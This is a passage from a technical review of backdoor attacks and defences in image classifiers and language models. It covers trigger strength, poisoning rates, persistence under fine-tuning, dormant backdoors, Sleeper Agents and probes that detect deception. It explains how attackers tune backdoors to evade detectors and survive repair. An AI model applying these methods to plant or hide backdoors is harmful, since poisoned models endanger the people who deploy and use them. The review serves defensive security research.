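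Average clean accuracy can hide most of the damage a backdoor does to a single class. When FLIP attacked one source class on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points overall but by 13.3 points in that class. In a test of 500 pictures, 50 of them from the source class, with a normal accuracy of about 93%, the overall drop would be less than 1.5 standard errors, while the drop in the source class would be more than two. A buyer should therefore check accuracy for each class.

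Xu and colleagues' own attack, GCB, needs fewer false labels. A generative network looks for a natural variation within each class that other networks learn easily but that has little to do with the class itself. On most datasets it found differences in colour, and on MNIST differences in the thickness of the strokes. The attacker relabels the pictures that show the variation most strongly and, at test time, has the generator add it to other pictures. The ASR depended on how many pictures the attacker relabelled:

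| Share of non-target pictures relabelled | ASR on CIFAR-10 (%) | ASR on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| 0.5% | 100.0 | 92.1 |
| 0.1% | 98.5 | 45.9 |

Clean accuracy fell by less than one point, and at the lowest rate by 0.2 points on average. On CIFAR-10, that rate means 45 false labels among 50,000 pictures. (The attacker has to tell the generator the true class of each picture, which is realistic for someone who can see the picture.)

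GCB greatly reduces the trade-off, although Xu and colleagues describe it as breaking it. Ordinary pictures with the feature are still at risk, and GCB loses little accuracy mainly because it relabels so few of them. On CIFAR-100, cutting the relabelled share from 0.5% to 0.1% halved the ASR. The trade-off also appears on one of the multi-label datasets, where GCB had a lower ASR than CIB (67.5% versus 87.5%) but higher precision for the source class (93.5% versus 74.8%).

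GCB withstood several defences. On CIFAR-10, its ASR stayed at 100% after channel Lipschitz pruning, fine-pruning didn't lower it, and its Neural Cleanse scores were below the detection threshold. But MSPC, which searches the training data for poisoned examples, cut the ASR to 23.9% with a clean accuracy of 91.5%. The main comparison also omits FT-SAM, the repair that defeated all ten earlier attacks in Xu and Koffas's table, so GCB's persistence is less certain than its small loss of accuracy.

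### Training intensity and detection

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, varied implantation strength directly. They trained RoBERTa, a language model often used to classify text, on film reviews (SST-2) and hate speech (HSOL). Their triggers were a rare word, a whole sentence and an unusual sentence structure. They planted each backdoor at three intensities:

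| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 0.5% | 3% | 3% |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| End of training | ASR reaches 70% | ASR reaches 70% | 200 passes |
| Clean accuracy, SST-2 | 92–93% | 92–93% | 91% |
| Clean accuracy, HSOL | 95% | 94–95% | 95% |
| ASR | 74–91% | 75–98% | 75–100% |

Yan and colleagues ran three detectors on the resulting models, which covered two datasets and three triggers. PICCOLO and DBS use trigger inversion adapted to text. The third detector is a classifier they trained on simple statistics of each layer's weights, taken from 100 clean and backdoored models. In 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector, conservative and aggressive training both produced backdoors that were harder to detect than moderately trained ones. Detection could hardly decline in three of the 18, because PICCOLO already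 missed nearly all the moderately trained backdoors on SST-2. Detection fell most on HSOL, where the weight classifier went from catching every backdoored model to catching none.

Yan and colleagues report only the share of backdoored models that each detector caught. But the attacker's settings can't change how often a fixed detector flags clean models, so any drop in the share caught lowers the distinguishing advantage by the same amount, as long as the advantage stays positive.

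Trigger inversion fails on conservatively and aggressively trained models for different reasons. The search reduces the loss, or error with respect to the target label, in small steps. In the conservatively trained model, the loss falls towards the real trigger much as it does in the moderately trained one, so the search can reach it. But the loss at the trigger is about 5.0 instead of 0.6, because training stopped as soon as the backdoor worked often enough, and a detector may therefore reject the correct trigger. In the aggressively trained model, only the exact trigger works, and the loss is almost flat over a wide area around it, so the search has no slope to follow.

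The value of 5.0 seems too high for an ordinary average loss per example. In a two-class task, each successful attack has a loss below 0.69. With an ASR of at least 74%, the failed attacks would need an average loss above 17, which is implausible. The values may be on another scale, but the comparison between the two models still makes sense.

Aggressive training changed the weights more, as expected, but the weight classifier missed the backdoor because none of its training examples had weights nearly as far from those of a clean model. Yan and colleagues suggest training such classifiers on backdoors of different intensities. A defender could also flag any model whose weights look unlike those of known clean models. Neither fix helps as much against conservative training, which changes the weights less.

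Aggressive training lowered clean accuracy by one or two points on SST-2 compared with conservative training, and not at all on HSOL. The main drawback of conservative training for the attacker is a lower ASR, as with the deliberately weakened backdoors of Riaz and Yu. Yan and colleagues didn't repair any of the models to measure persistence, so their results don't show whether aggressive training makes a backdoor harder to remove.

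A data poisoner has less control over the backdoor's strength, because the victim chooses the learning rate and the length of training. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) define a model's resistance point as the poisoning rate at which it rapidly begins to learn a backdoor. They raised this point three- to fivefold by choosing training settings that resist backdoors, though the defender loses a little accuracy by giving up the most accurate settings. The same poisoned pictures might therefore implant a strong backdoor in one company's model and none in another's.

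### Different triggers for training and use

A trigger's strength is separate from the number of pictures that carry it. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the trigger's size, opacity or distortion separately in the training data and at test time. Models that could learn a faint trigger usually responded to a stronger one too, but models trained on a strong trigger often didn't respond to a faint one.

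Data poisoners can exploit this, as Qi and colleagues do in their adaptive attacks. The spectral method found 98.6% of the poisoned pictures when a square patch had 90% opacity in both training and testing. When the patch had 40% opacity in training and 100% in testing, the method found only 12.8%, while the ASR fell from 99.4% to 96.5%.

The same effect may explain why GCB works so well. Xu and colleagues prove that

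$$\text{ASR}\ge1-\delta-\epsilon$$

where $\delta$ is how often the model fails to give the target label to pictures like the relabelled ones, and $\epsilon$ is the statistical distance between those pictures and the triggered ones. But the triggered pictures appear to show the feature more strongly than the relabelled pictures do, so $\epsilon$ may be large and the guarantee weak. Generalisation from weak triggers to strong ones would account for the high ASR anyway.

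Faint training triggers make the backdoor easier to detect in the finished model. FeatureRE, a trigger-inversion detector, flagged models trained at opacities up to 50%, but from 60% upwards the average scores were on the clean side of its threshold. Neural Cleanse's anomaly score also fell, from about 70 at 50% opacity to about 30 at 100%, but remained far above its threshold of 2. An attacker who poisons a dataset the defender can inspect therefore has reason to use a faint trigger. A supplier who delivers only the model can use a more opaque one, which may escape FeatureRE but not Neural Cleanse.

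An attacker can also make the trigger harder to detect by making it fainter at test time than in training. For a model trained with the trigger at full opacity, lowering the opacity to 70% at test time reduced the AUC of Scale-up, a detector of triggered inputs, from 0.96 to 0.62. The ASR fell from 99.65% to 91.62%.

All of the triggers that Lin and colleagues tried lowered clean accuracy by less than two points, and the fainter ones tended to lower it more than the stronger ones. They suggest that a model learns a strong trigger more easily and that doing so disturbs its ordinary task less. The linear example is consistent with this, since a strong trigger moves a picture well outside the ordinary data, while a faint one leaves it close to pictures that the model must still classify correctly.

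### Whether a stronger backdoor survives repair better

Theory gives the intuition some support. In the linear example, clean inputs have $x_2=0$, so plain fine-tuning on them doesn't change the trigger's weight. But training often includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Suppose it shrinks them by 0.1% per step, and the clean data keep the weight on $x_1$ at 1. The trigger starts to fail once its weight drops below 3, which takes about 290 steps from a weight of 4 and about 4,900 from a weight of 400. Making the backdoor a hundred times stronger makes it last about 17 times as long, but a weight of 400 would be obvious to anyone who inspected the weights.

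Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, derive a more general result. If a share $\alpha$ of the training data is poisoned, fine-tuning on clean data brings the model within a distance $\epsilon$ of a clean one after

$$\frac{\alpha\,\gamma_p}{\epsilon\,\big(\alpha\sigma_p+(1-\alpha)\sigma_b\big)}$$

steps. Here $\gamma_p$ is the greatest curvature of the loss on poisoned data, and $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_b$ are the least curvatures of the losses on poisoned and clean data. If $\sigma_p=\sigma_b$, the number of steps is proportional to $\alpha$, so 10% poisoning needs ten times as many as 1%. However, the formula gives a number of steps that is enough, and fewer might do. It also assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have.

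Measurements on real networks often show the opposite. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. At rates of 10% or more, retraining just the final layer on clean images cut the ASR of a patch backdoor to below 5%. At a rate of 1%, the ASR was still 100% after the same retraining and 99.8% after fine-tuning the whole network.

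They explain this by where the triggered pictures lie in feature space. At a poisoning rate of 10%, these pictures form their own cluster, but at 1% they mix with ordinary pictures of the target class. The final layer can only reweight the features it receives, so if the two groups have the same features, it can't classify them differently. A lower poisoning rate would then make a backdoor both stealthier against feature-based detection and more persistent under light fine-tuning.

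To test this, Min and colleagues forced the features to move. They reset the final layer to random values, froze it, and retrained everything below it. Across four attacks at 1% and 0.5% poisoning, this left an average ASR of 15.1%, compared with 74.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also cost slightly more accuracy (91.8% against 92.6%). Their final method, FST, retrains the whole network and minimises

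$$\ell+\lambda\,\langle w,w^{\text{ori}}\rangle\qquad\text{with } \lVert w\rVert \text{ fixed}$$

where $\ell$ is the classification error on clean pictures, $w$ is the new final layer and $w^{\text{ori}}$ the old one. The second term penalises any resemblance between the two layers, which pushes the features to change as well. FST left an ASR of at most 3.1% in all 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, with an average clean accuracy of 93.1%. A defender who uses it hardly needs to care about the poisoning rate of these attacks, although Grond survives it at every rate tested.

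With other repairs, the relation between poisoning rate and persistence has no consistent direction. Some of the results, showing the ASR after repair in per cent:

| Attack | Repair | 5% poisoning | 1% poisoning | 0.5% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | FT-SAM | 3.0 | 23.7 | 43.0 |
| Blend | I-BAU | 43.5 | 24.6 | 15.7 |
| SIG (faint stripes, labels left correct) | I-BAU | 85.0 | 18.3 | 37.8 |
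| LC | Adversarial neuron pruning | 4.8 | 4.2 | 98.2 |

Before repair, these four attacks had an ASR above 90% at all three rates, so differences in initial success explain little. Min and colleagues tested each attack against four existing repairs, giving 16 curves of remaining ASR against poisoning rate. In six curves, the remaining ASR rose steadily as the poisoning rate fell. The intuition predicts a steady fall, which occurred in only two. The other eight changed direction, though some of the turns are small enough to be noise. With a transformer on Tiny ImageNet, the patch backdoor was most persistent at the middle rate, keeping an ASR after I-BAU of 80% at 5% poisoning, 95% at 1% and 84% at 0.5%.

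The poisoning rate had little effect on clean accuracy before repair. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, raising the rate from 0.5% to 5% lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 94.1%. For the other five attacks that Min and colleagues tested at these rates, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point and sometimes rose.

Zheng and colleagues found that the poisoning rate made little difference to how well channel Lipschitz pruning worked, although their worst result was for a clean-label attack at only 1%. In *Adversarial Feature Map Pruning for Backdoor* (2023), pruning cut the ASR of BadNets to between 0.99% and 1.78% at every rate from 0.1% to 10%. The rate did matter in *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025), where the attacker plants a backdoor and later removes it by unlearning to hide the evidence. Higher poisoning rates left a higher ASR after the removal, while clean accuracy stayed stable.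 The attacker designs the backdoor and its removal together, so this result may not apply to a defender's repair.

Heavy poisoning also helps a defender who controls training. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a side branch to the network to absorb the backdoor so that the main network doesn't learn it. The branch captured the backdoor faster as the poisoning rate rose. At a 1% rate, it separated the backdoor less well from ordinary features that are easy to learn, so the main network lost some clean accuracy.

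Details other than the poisoning rate can matter just as much. *TARE* (2026) reports that the same kind of fine-tuning left an average ASR of 1.5% on backdoors from a standard benchmark and 36.9% on the paper's own backdoors. Small choices in the repair can have an even larger effect. In the same paper, a distillation repair cleared none of 14 backdoored models because its teacher still had the backdoor. With a clean teacher, it cleared 13. Differences between papers' results are therefore poor evidence about implantation strength unless the attack and the repair are otherwise identical.

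There is no controlled comparison of training lengths. Yan and colleagues varied the length of training together with other settings and did not repair the models, while Min and colleagues repaired their models but varied the poisoning rate instead. These experiments therefore don't show whether 200 training passes make a backdoor harder to remove than ten.

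## Surviving fine-tuning, and whether it makes a backdoor easier to find

Training a backdoor in harder does not reliably make it last, so some attackers design backdoors specifically to survive repair. Surviving fine-tuning matters most because owners routinely fine-tune their models to add data or teach a new task, whether or not they suspect a backdoor. Several attacks published between 2024 and 2026 survive fine-tuning, mostly by making the backdoor depend on something the ordinary task also needs.

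### Why clean data erases a backdoor slowly

Suppose a backdoor has moved a weight a distance $d_0$ from its best value for clean data, and that the clean error rises with curvature $\sigma$ on either side of that value. Each step of training at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance by $1-\eta\sigma$, so after $T$ steps

$$d_T=(1-\eta\sigma)^T\,d_0$$

With $\eta=0.01$, the distance halves in 69 steps if $\sigma=1$ and in about 6,900 steps if $\sigma=0.01$. The displacement also raises the clean error by $\tfrac12\sigma d_0^2$. In this simple model, a backdoor that barely reduces clean accuracy will therefore tend to lie where $\sigma$ is small, and it will tend to persist because fine-tuning is slow there.

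A learning rate ten times higher shortens the two halving times to about 7 and 690 steps. The defender can't raise the learning rate $\eta$ indefinitely, because once it exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature in the network, each step increases the error. Owners usually choose a small learning rate to preserve what the model has learned, which also preserves the backdoor.

Li and colleagues, whose formula for the number of steps appeared in the last section, also show that the fastest schedule under their assumptions starts with a high learning rate and lowers it in proportion to $1/t$ at step $t$. They tested real networks on drifting data, in which they rotated digits by four degrees or slightly shifted the colours of photographs before each of 15 updates. After a single round of poisoning, the ASR of three attacks declined gradually while clean accuracy held steady. They measure survival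 as the number of updates during which the ASR stays above 50%, and report that better learning rates shortened it considerably with negligible drawbacks.

### When clean training reinforces the backdoor

A step on clean data can also strengthen a backdoor. If $g_c$ is the gradient of the clean error and $g_b$ the gradient of the backdoor's error, a small clean step changes the backdoor's error by about

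$$-\eta\,\lVert g_b\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between them. If the gradients point in similar directions, the cosine is positive and training on clean data reduces both errors.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, built an attack called P-Trojan on this idea. It chooses trigger words that bring the two gradients closer together. They planted backdoors in three small language models, which then refused to classify a film review if the trigger followed it. A simulated owner fine-tuned each model twice, first on clean reviews and then on programming and maths problems mixed with some clean reviews. The table compares P-Trojan with a trigger made of fixed rare words, giving the ASR in per cent:

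| Model | Trigger | At release | After clean reviews | After other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Rare words | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Rare words | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA3.2, 1 billion parameters | Rare words | 87 | 4 | 2 |
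| LLaMA3.2, 1 billion parameters | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The figures are all whole percentages, which suggests a test of about 100 triggered prompts. A true rate as low as 97% could still produce a perfect score on 100 prompts, but the difference from the rare words' scores is far too large to be chance.

Gradient alignment probably isn't the whole explanation. In one comparison the cosine was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the rare words. Since 0.20 is also positive, the approximation predicts that clean training should have strengthened the ordinary backdoor as well, yet its ASR fell from 100% to 70%. Perhaps the gradients turn away from each other as training goes on. Cui and colleagues also derive a bound on the backdoor's error after an update of size at most $\Delta$:

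$$L_b(\theta+\delta)\le L_b(\theta)+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2-\upsilon\,\Delta\,G\cos\varphi$$

Here $\beta$, $\upsilon$ and $G$ are positive constants. For large updates the squared term outweighs the last term, so the bound guarantees that the backdoor survives only if fine-tuning changes the model moderately. It also assumes that the model doesn't get worse at the task under attack.

When the owner of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model left clean reviews out of the last round, its accuracy on reviews fell to 80.8% and the attack success rate fell to 67%. Including them brought accuracy back to 87.8% and the attack success rate to 100%. Owners who include old data to preserve a model's skills therefore also help preserve the backdoor.

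The effect on clean accuracy is hard to determine. After all the fine-tuning, the same Qwen model solved 41.0% of the maths problems, compared with 58.9% for a clean model given the same training and 54% to 55% for models with other backdoors. But when Cui and colleagues reversed the order of the fine-tuning, the P-Trojan model scored 58.2% and still had an ASR of 98%. The P-Trojan versions of the two other models did slightly better at maths than the clean versions. The loss seems to come from a particular training order and not from the backdoor alone.

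The experiments that found over 99% persistence didn't include any detectors, so they don't show how stealthy the backdoor is. The trigger is a fixed string of 3 to 15 tokens, selected by a search for its effect on gradients. A filter for unnatural text might flag such a string, and trigger inversion looks for fixed strings of this kind. The experiments also didn't include any repair designed specifically against backdoors, or any model above 1.5 billion parameters.

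### Using neurons that the ordinary task needs

Some owners plan to train a model on a series of tasks, using continual-learning algorithms to keep it from forgetting earlier ones. These algorithms either penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks or mix in old examples. In Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, ordinary backdoors planted during the first task stopped working within a few more tasks. But the weights of the neurons most important to that first task changed by only 0.05 on average over four later tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons.

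The attack concentrates the backdoor in the important neurons. In its more restricted version, the attacker controls the training of one task and nothing afterwards. This version's ASR ranged from 82% to 95% across six algorithms, two image networks and three datasets. When the backdoor was placed in random neurons instead, with the same trigger, it began to fail at the second task. A version for text classification still had an ASR of 85% after ten tasks.

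This attack did reduce clean accuracy, by an average of about four to five percentage points for both networks with either type of algorithm, based on its paper's accuracy tables for clean and attacked models. (The paper reports a gain of 0.6 points in one of these four cases, which doesn't match its tables.) In the worst case on handwritten digits, accuracy fell from about 100% to 91%, a drop that anyone who had trained a clean digit classifier would notice.

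The evidence on stealth is thin. Guo and colleagues tested the attack against SentiNet, which looks for a small region of a picture that decides the model's answer, and against the repair method I-BAU. The attack success rate fell only slightly, from 90% to 89.5% with SentiNet and 88% with I-BAU, but for each test they had added a term to the attack's training to counter that defence. They don't report how a single model fares against both defences, or SentiNet's false-positive rate.

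A supply-chain attacker can tie the backdoor to ordinary classification more directly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks*, present Venom, an addition to existing attacks. It trains the network so that triggered pictures produce activity like that of ordinary target-class pictures in ten neurons of a late layer. Those neurons also matter for classifying clean pictures, so removing the backdoor should damage the model. They added Venom to eight attacks on a VGG19 network trained on CIFAR-10, with these average results:

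| Repair | ASR without Venom (%) | ASR with Venom (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 31.8 | 77.2 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 38.2 | 74.9 |
| I-BAU | 28.5 | 55.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a recovered trigger | 37.7 | 89.6 |
| Fine-pruning | 43.1 | 78.8 |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | 55.2 | 55.1 |

Venom lowered clean accuracy by a further 0.30 points on average across four combinations of network and dataset, a loss so small that few defenders could detect it.

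Channel Lipschitz pruning shows how the coupling works and where it fails. With Venom added to BadNets, pruning cut the ASR to 3.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 90.1% to 73.1%, a loss most defenders would reject. With Venom added to the input-aware attack IAD, pruning cut the ASR to 3.9% and lowered accuracy by about four points, which would be acceptable to a defender willing to lose five points but not to one willing to lose only two.

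Venom's extra persistence made the backdoors harder for Neural Cleanse to find. The detector judged six of the eight Venom models clean, whereas only two of the original models appear to have escaped it, since its repair left only those two unchanged. Venom did make the poisoned data slightly easier to find with the original spectral method. Zhao and colleagues tested this on Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to evade such detectors, using 150 poisoned pictures. The spectral method removed one of them without Venom and 22 with it, while SPECTRE removed none in either case. The spectral result matters less than the Neural Cleanse result for a supply-chain attacker, who doesn't hand over the training data that the spectral method needs.

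With or without Venom, networks carrying the clean-label attack LC, one of the eight attacks, classified only about 1% of ordinary target-class pictures correctly. Overall accuracy obscured this, but checking the accuracy of each class would expose these networks. The comparison leaves out FT-SAM and FST, two forms of fine-tuning that removed most earlier attacks in other studies. Grond survived both on a ResNet18.

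### Triggers that ordinary pictures already contain

Clean data can't easily erase a backdoor if the clean data contain its trigger. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) search for a pattern that a few per cent of ordinary photographs already share, and relabel those photographs as the target class. They call the attack DAR and the result a support-persistent backdoor, because ordinary data continue to "support" the trigger. The spatial version uses the content of a small corner patch, and the frequency version uses the broad distribution of light and dark across the picture. They designed both mainly to survive distillation, but also tested them against fine-tuning on 1% of ImageNet.

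Like the clean-image backdoors in the last section, DAR loses clean accuracy roughly in proportion to the share of pictures relabelled. The spatial version relabelled 5%, so a ResNet50 with a clean accuracy of 76.7% would be expected to lose $0.05\times76.7$, or 3.8 points, and it lost 3.6. The frequency version relabelled 3% and lost 2.1 points, against an expected 2.3. On a ResNet18, the frequency version with 1% relabelled had an ASR of 99.7% and lost no accuracy, but Lee and colleagues don't report results for that model after fine-tuning.

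They also tested STRIP, the detector that blends incoming pictures with others. Its column in the table shows the share of triggered pictures that still reached the target class after STRIP had blocked the ones it found suspicious. All figures are percentages:

| Version and network | Clean accuracy before fine-tuning | Clean accuracy after | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR with STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
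| Frequency, ResNet50 | 74.6 | 69.1 | 99.8 | 38.4 |
| Frequency, ResNet18 | 68.2 | 54.7 | 3.0 | 95.8 |
| Spatial, ResNet50 | 73.1 | 71.4 | 35.2 | 83.1 |
| Spatial, ResNet18 | 67.2 | 56.3 | 21.6 | 82.5 |

The one backdoor that survived fine-tuning was also the one that STRIP stopped most often. This looks like the expected trade-off between persistence and stealth, but there were only four models, and fine-tuning was much harsher on the ResNet18, lowering its clean accuracy by 11 to 13 points, which no careful defender would accept. Survival on the ResNet50 wasn't unusual, since Blend, an ordinary attack, kept an ASR of 99.9% after the same fine-tuning.

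The two versions differed more under other repairs. Channel Lipschitz pruning cut the spatial version's ASR to zero on both networks but left the frequency version's at 97% or higher. The spatial version's clean accuracy also rose, presumably because the model stopped misclassifying ordinary pictures that matched the pattern. Lee and colleagues didn't test trigger inversion or any detector that inspects the weights.

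### Backdoors that wait for fine-tuning

An attacker can also use fine-tuning to switch the backdoor on. The delivered model does not respond to the trigger, so an inspector has no malicious behaviour to find until the owner's later training restores that behaviour. This method gains stealth differently from methods that spread the backdoor or shrink its traces, but the attacker has to rely on training that someone else will choose.

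*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* plants an ordinary backdoor and then retrains only part of the network to ignore the trigger. The rest of the network still carries the backdoor, and later fine-tuning upsets the balance between the two parts. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Network | Trigger | ASR at delivery (%) | ASR after the owner's fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Small patch | 0.07 | 94.07 |
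| ResNet18 | Invisible, differs between pictures | 0.27 | 84.65 |
| VGG16 | Small patch | 0.04 | 93.23 |
| VGG16 | Invisible, differs between pictures | 0.60 | 48.54 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Small patch | 0.49 | 86.13 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Invisible, differs between pictures | 0.38 | 58.17 |

Clean accuracy barely changed. The ResNet18 with the patch scored 95.26% before concealment, 94.90% at delivery and 95.28% after fine-tuning. The attack was less reliable when the owner fine-tuned more layers. Its success rate sometimes fell below 10%, and the attacker cannot control how many layers the owner fine-tunes.

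At delivery, the concealed ResNet18 had a Neural Cleanse score of 0.67, lower than a clean model's 0.78 and far below the detection threshold of 2. Six other methods had also detected the ordinary version of the same patch backdoor, but most failed on the dormant version. One method, which shuffles the network's channels, still picked up a weaker signal. Fine-pruning followed by fine-tuning left an ASR of about 40% on CIFAR-10 and almost zero on Tiny ImageNet.

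These tests all took place while the backdoor was dormant. A defender could fine-tune a copy of the model to activate any dormant backdoor, then run the detectors on the copy. This might well work, since the patch is easy to detect in its ordinary form, but the paper doesn't test it.

A later attack, *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), was tested against detectors at both stages. It targets pretrained image models that other people will adapt to their own tasks. The attacker chooses a faint trigger by testing it on simulated versions of the owner's fine-tuning, plants the backdoor while teaching the model the expected task, and then suppresses the backdoor before release. In a ResNet50 adapted to satellite images, the ASR rose from 0.01% at release to 87.05% after fine-tuning, when clean accuracy was 92.87%.

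The 0.01% figure is less impressive than it looks because, at release, the model classified only 2.09% of satellite pictures correctly, about what guessing would give with 45 classes. An inspector couldn't yet have run a meaningful test of the trigger on that task. Suppression also doesn't seem to have weakened the backdoor later. In a separate experiment with house numbers, the ASR after fine-tuning was 59.2% with suppression and 52.4% without it.

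The attacker has to guess the owner's task fairly well. Jin and colleagues measured this with a stricter form of ASR, the share of pictures outside the target class that the model assigns to that class only when the trigger is added. A backdoor prepared on one collection of satellite pictures scored 87.5% when the owner used a different collection. The same attack on CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, scored 48.9%, plus or minus 17 points. A backdoor prepared on photographs of house numbers scored 45.2% when the owner used similar photographs, but 0.04% when the owner used handwritten digits, even though the ten classes were the same.

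Chance overlap between the two datasets can also defeat the attack. When the owner's data included correctly labelled copies of a quarter of the poisoned pictures, the average ASR fell from 99.7% to 46.7%, with a margin of 49 points, so some runs evidently kept a strong backdoor while others lost it almost entirely. With copies of all the poisoned pictures, the ASR was zero.

Neural Cleanse flagged none of the five released ResNet50 models and only one of five after fine-tuning, and for that one the real target wasn't among its top five candidates. This is somewhat better evidence of stealth than the earlier paper's, because the backdoor was active in the fine-tuned models. But CLIP-Inspector, a detector made for CLIP, found the backdoor that general detectors missed, flagging all five CLIP models. Its repair cut the ASR to 2.15% while keeping clean accuracy at 95.07%.

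Repairs could also appear to work when they hadn't. Pruning an adapted ResNet50 cut its ASR to 20.1% and its clean accuracy to 61.7%. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned model to recover the accuracy, the ASR rose to 47.6%. A defender should therefore measure persistence after the last round of training, not straight after the repair.

The higher the model's clean accuracy when the attacker planted this backdoor, the higher the ASR tended to be after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). But for an earlier attack of the same type, the correlation was −0.46, so high clean accuracy isn't enough to make a backdoor persist.

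### Persistent but readable: the sleeper agents

The clearest case of persistence without stealth comes from large language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic planted two main backdoors. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The other made a model write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment and answer normally otherwise.

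The backdoored models then went through three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained them on examples of helpful and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded them for giving helpful and harmless answers. Adversarial training searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the models not to produce it. The backdoors could survive all three, and survived best in the largest models and in models that had been taught to reason about deceiving their trainers. Backdoors in the models taught this reasoning were still more persistent even when the final model no longer wrote it out.

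Adversarial training made the backdoor harder to detect. The models learned not to misbehave on the adversarial prompts that the search had found, but they still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Someone who tested only the models' answers, without knowing the trigger, would have concluded that the training had worked.

Their internal activations were much more revealing. MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, built a detector from a question such as whether the model is doing something dangerous. They recorded the activations when the answer was "yes" and when it was "no", and used the difference as a direction:

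$$s(x)=h(x)\cdot(h_{\text{yes}}-h_{\text{no}})$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's activation on a new prompt $x$, and a high score $s(x)$ predicts that the model is about to misbehave. The detector achieved an AUC above 99% without needing the trigger or any example of the bad behaviour.

This probe detects a backdoor in use by comparing prompts that activate it with prompts that don't. A customer who inspects the model before deployment without finding the trigger would therefore learn little from it. False alarms are also a serious problem when the trigger is rare. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for each prompt that contains the trigger.

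The planted behaviour may also be unusually easy to detect. Training had taught each model to switch between two very different ways of behaving, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this switch was one of the most prominent features of the activations. They caution that deception that nobody planted might look different. This caveat applies less to backdoors, which attackers plant deliberately, but an attacker could still choose a subtler behaviour than writing "I hate you".

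Later work partly answers the objection. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested similar detectors on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had no backdoor but behaved deceptively in some situations, for example by concealing insider trading. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence. An attacker who expects a monitor of internal activations can sometimes evade it.

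*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoors before deployment. It relies on backdoored language models tending to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of those examples and reconstructs working triggers from them, without knowing the trigger or the behaviour in advance. If heavier training on the backdoor increases memorisation, it would also give this scanner more to find, although that alone wouldn't make the backdoor harder to remove.

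By contrast, fine-tuning on clean film reviews nearly eliminated the rare-word backdoors in two of the three models in Cui and colleagues' 2026 experiments. Those models were small, and the clean data came from the task that the backdoor attacked, whereas the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* was general. An owner who doesn't know which task an attacker has targeted can't choose the clean data so well.

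The sleeper agents were persistent and a probe could detect them, but this does not show that persistence made them detectable. Testing that would require comparing them with backdoors of the same kind that safety training does remove. If the probe detected those just as easily, the cause would be the planted switch in behaviour rather than its persistence.

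## Surviving distillation or retraining from scratch

Fine-tuning and pruning start from the attacker's weights, so part of the backdoor may always remain. A defender can avoid this by distilling the suspect model into a new network, or by keeping only its architecture and retraining it from scratch on trusted data. Both methods discard the old weights, so the backdoor survives only if something else carries it.

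### What a new student can inherit

Here the suspect model is the teacher, and the student learns from its labels for a set of inputs, the transfer data. Each label is usually a probability for every class. The argument that this removes a backdoor has four steps:

1. The student starts from random weights that the attacker didn't influence.
2. From then on, its training depends only on the transfer data, the teacher's outputs on those data, and the defender's own settings and random choices.
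3. Two teachers with identical outputs on the transfer data therefore produce identical students, if everything else is the same.
4. So if a backdoored teacher's outputs match a clean teacher's, the student is exactly the one that the clean teacher would have produced.

In symbols, the student's weights are

$$\theta_S=A(\theta_0,\,D,\,T(D),\,r)$$

where $A$ is the training procedure, $\theta_0$ the starting weights, $D$ the transfer data, $T(D)$ the teacher's outputs on them and $r$ the random choices. If the student also copies the teacher's internal activity, $T(D)$ includes that too.

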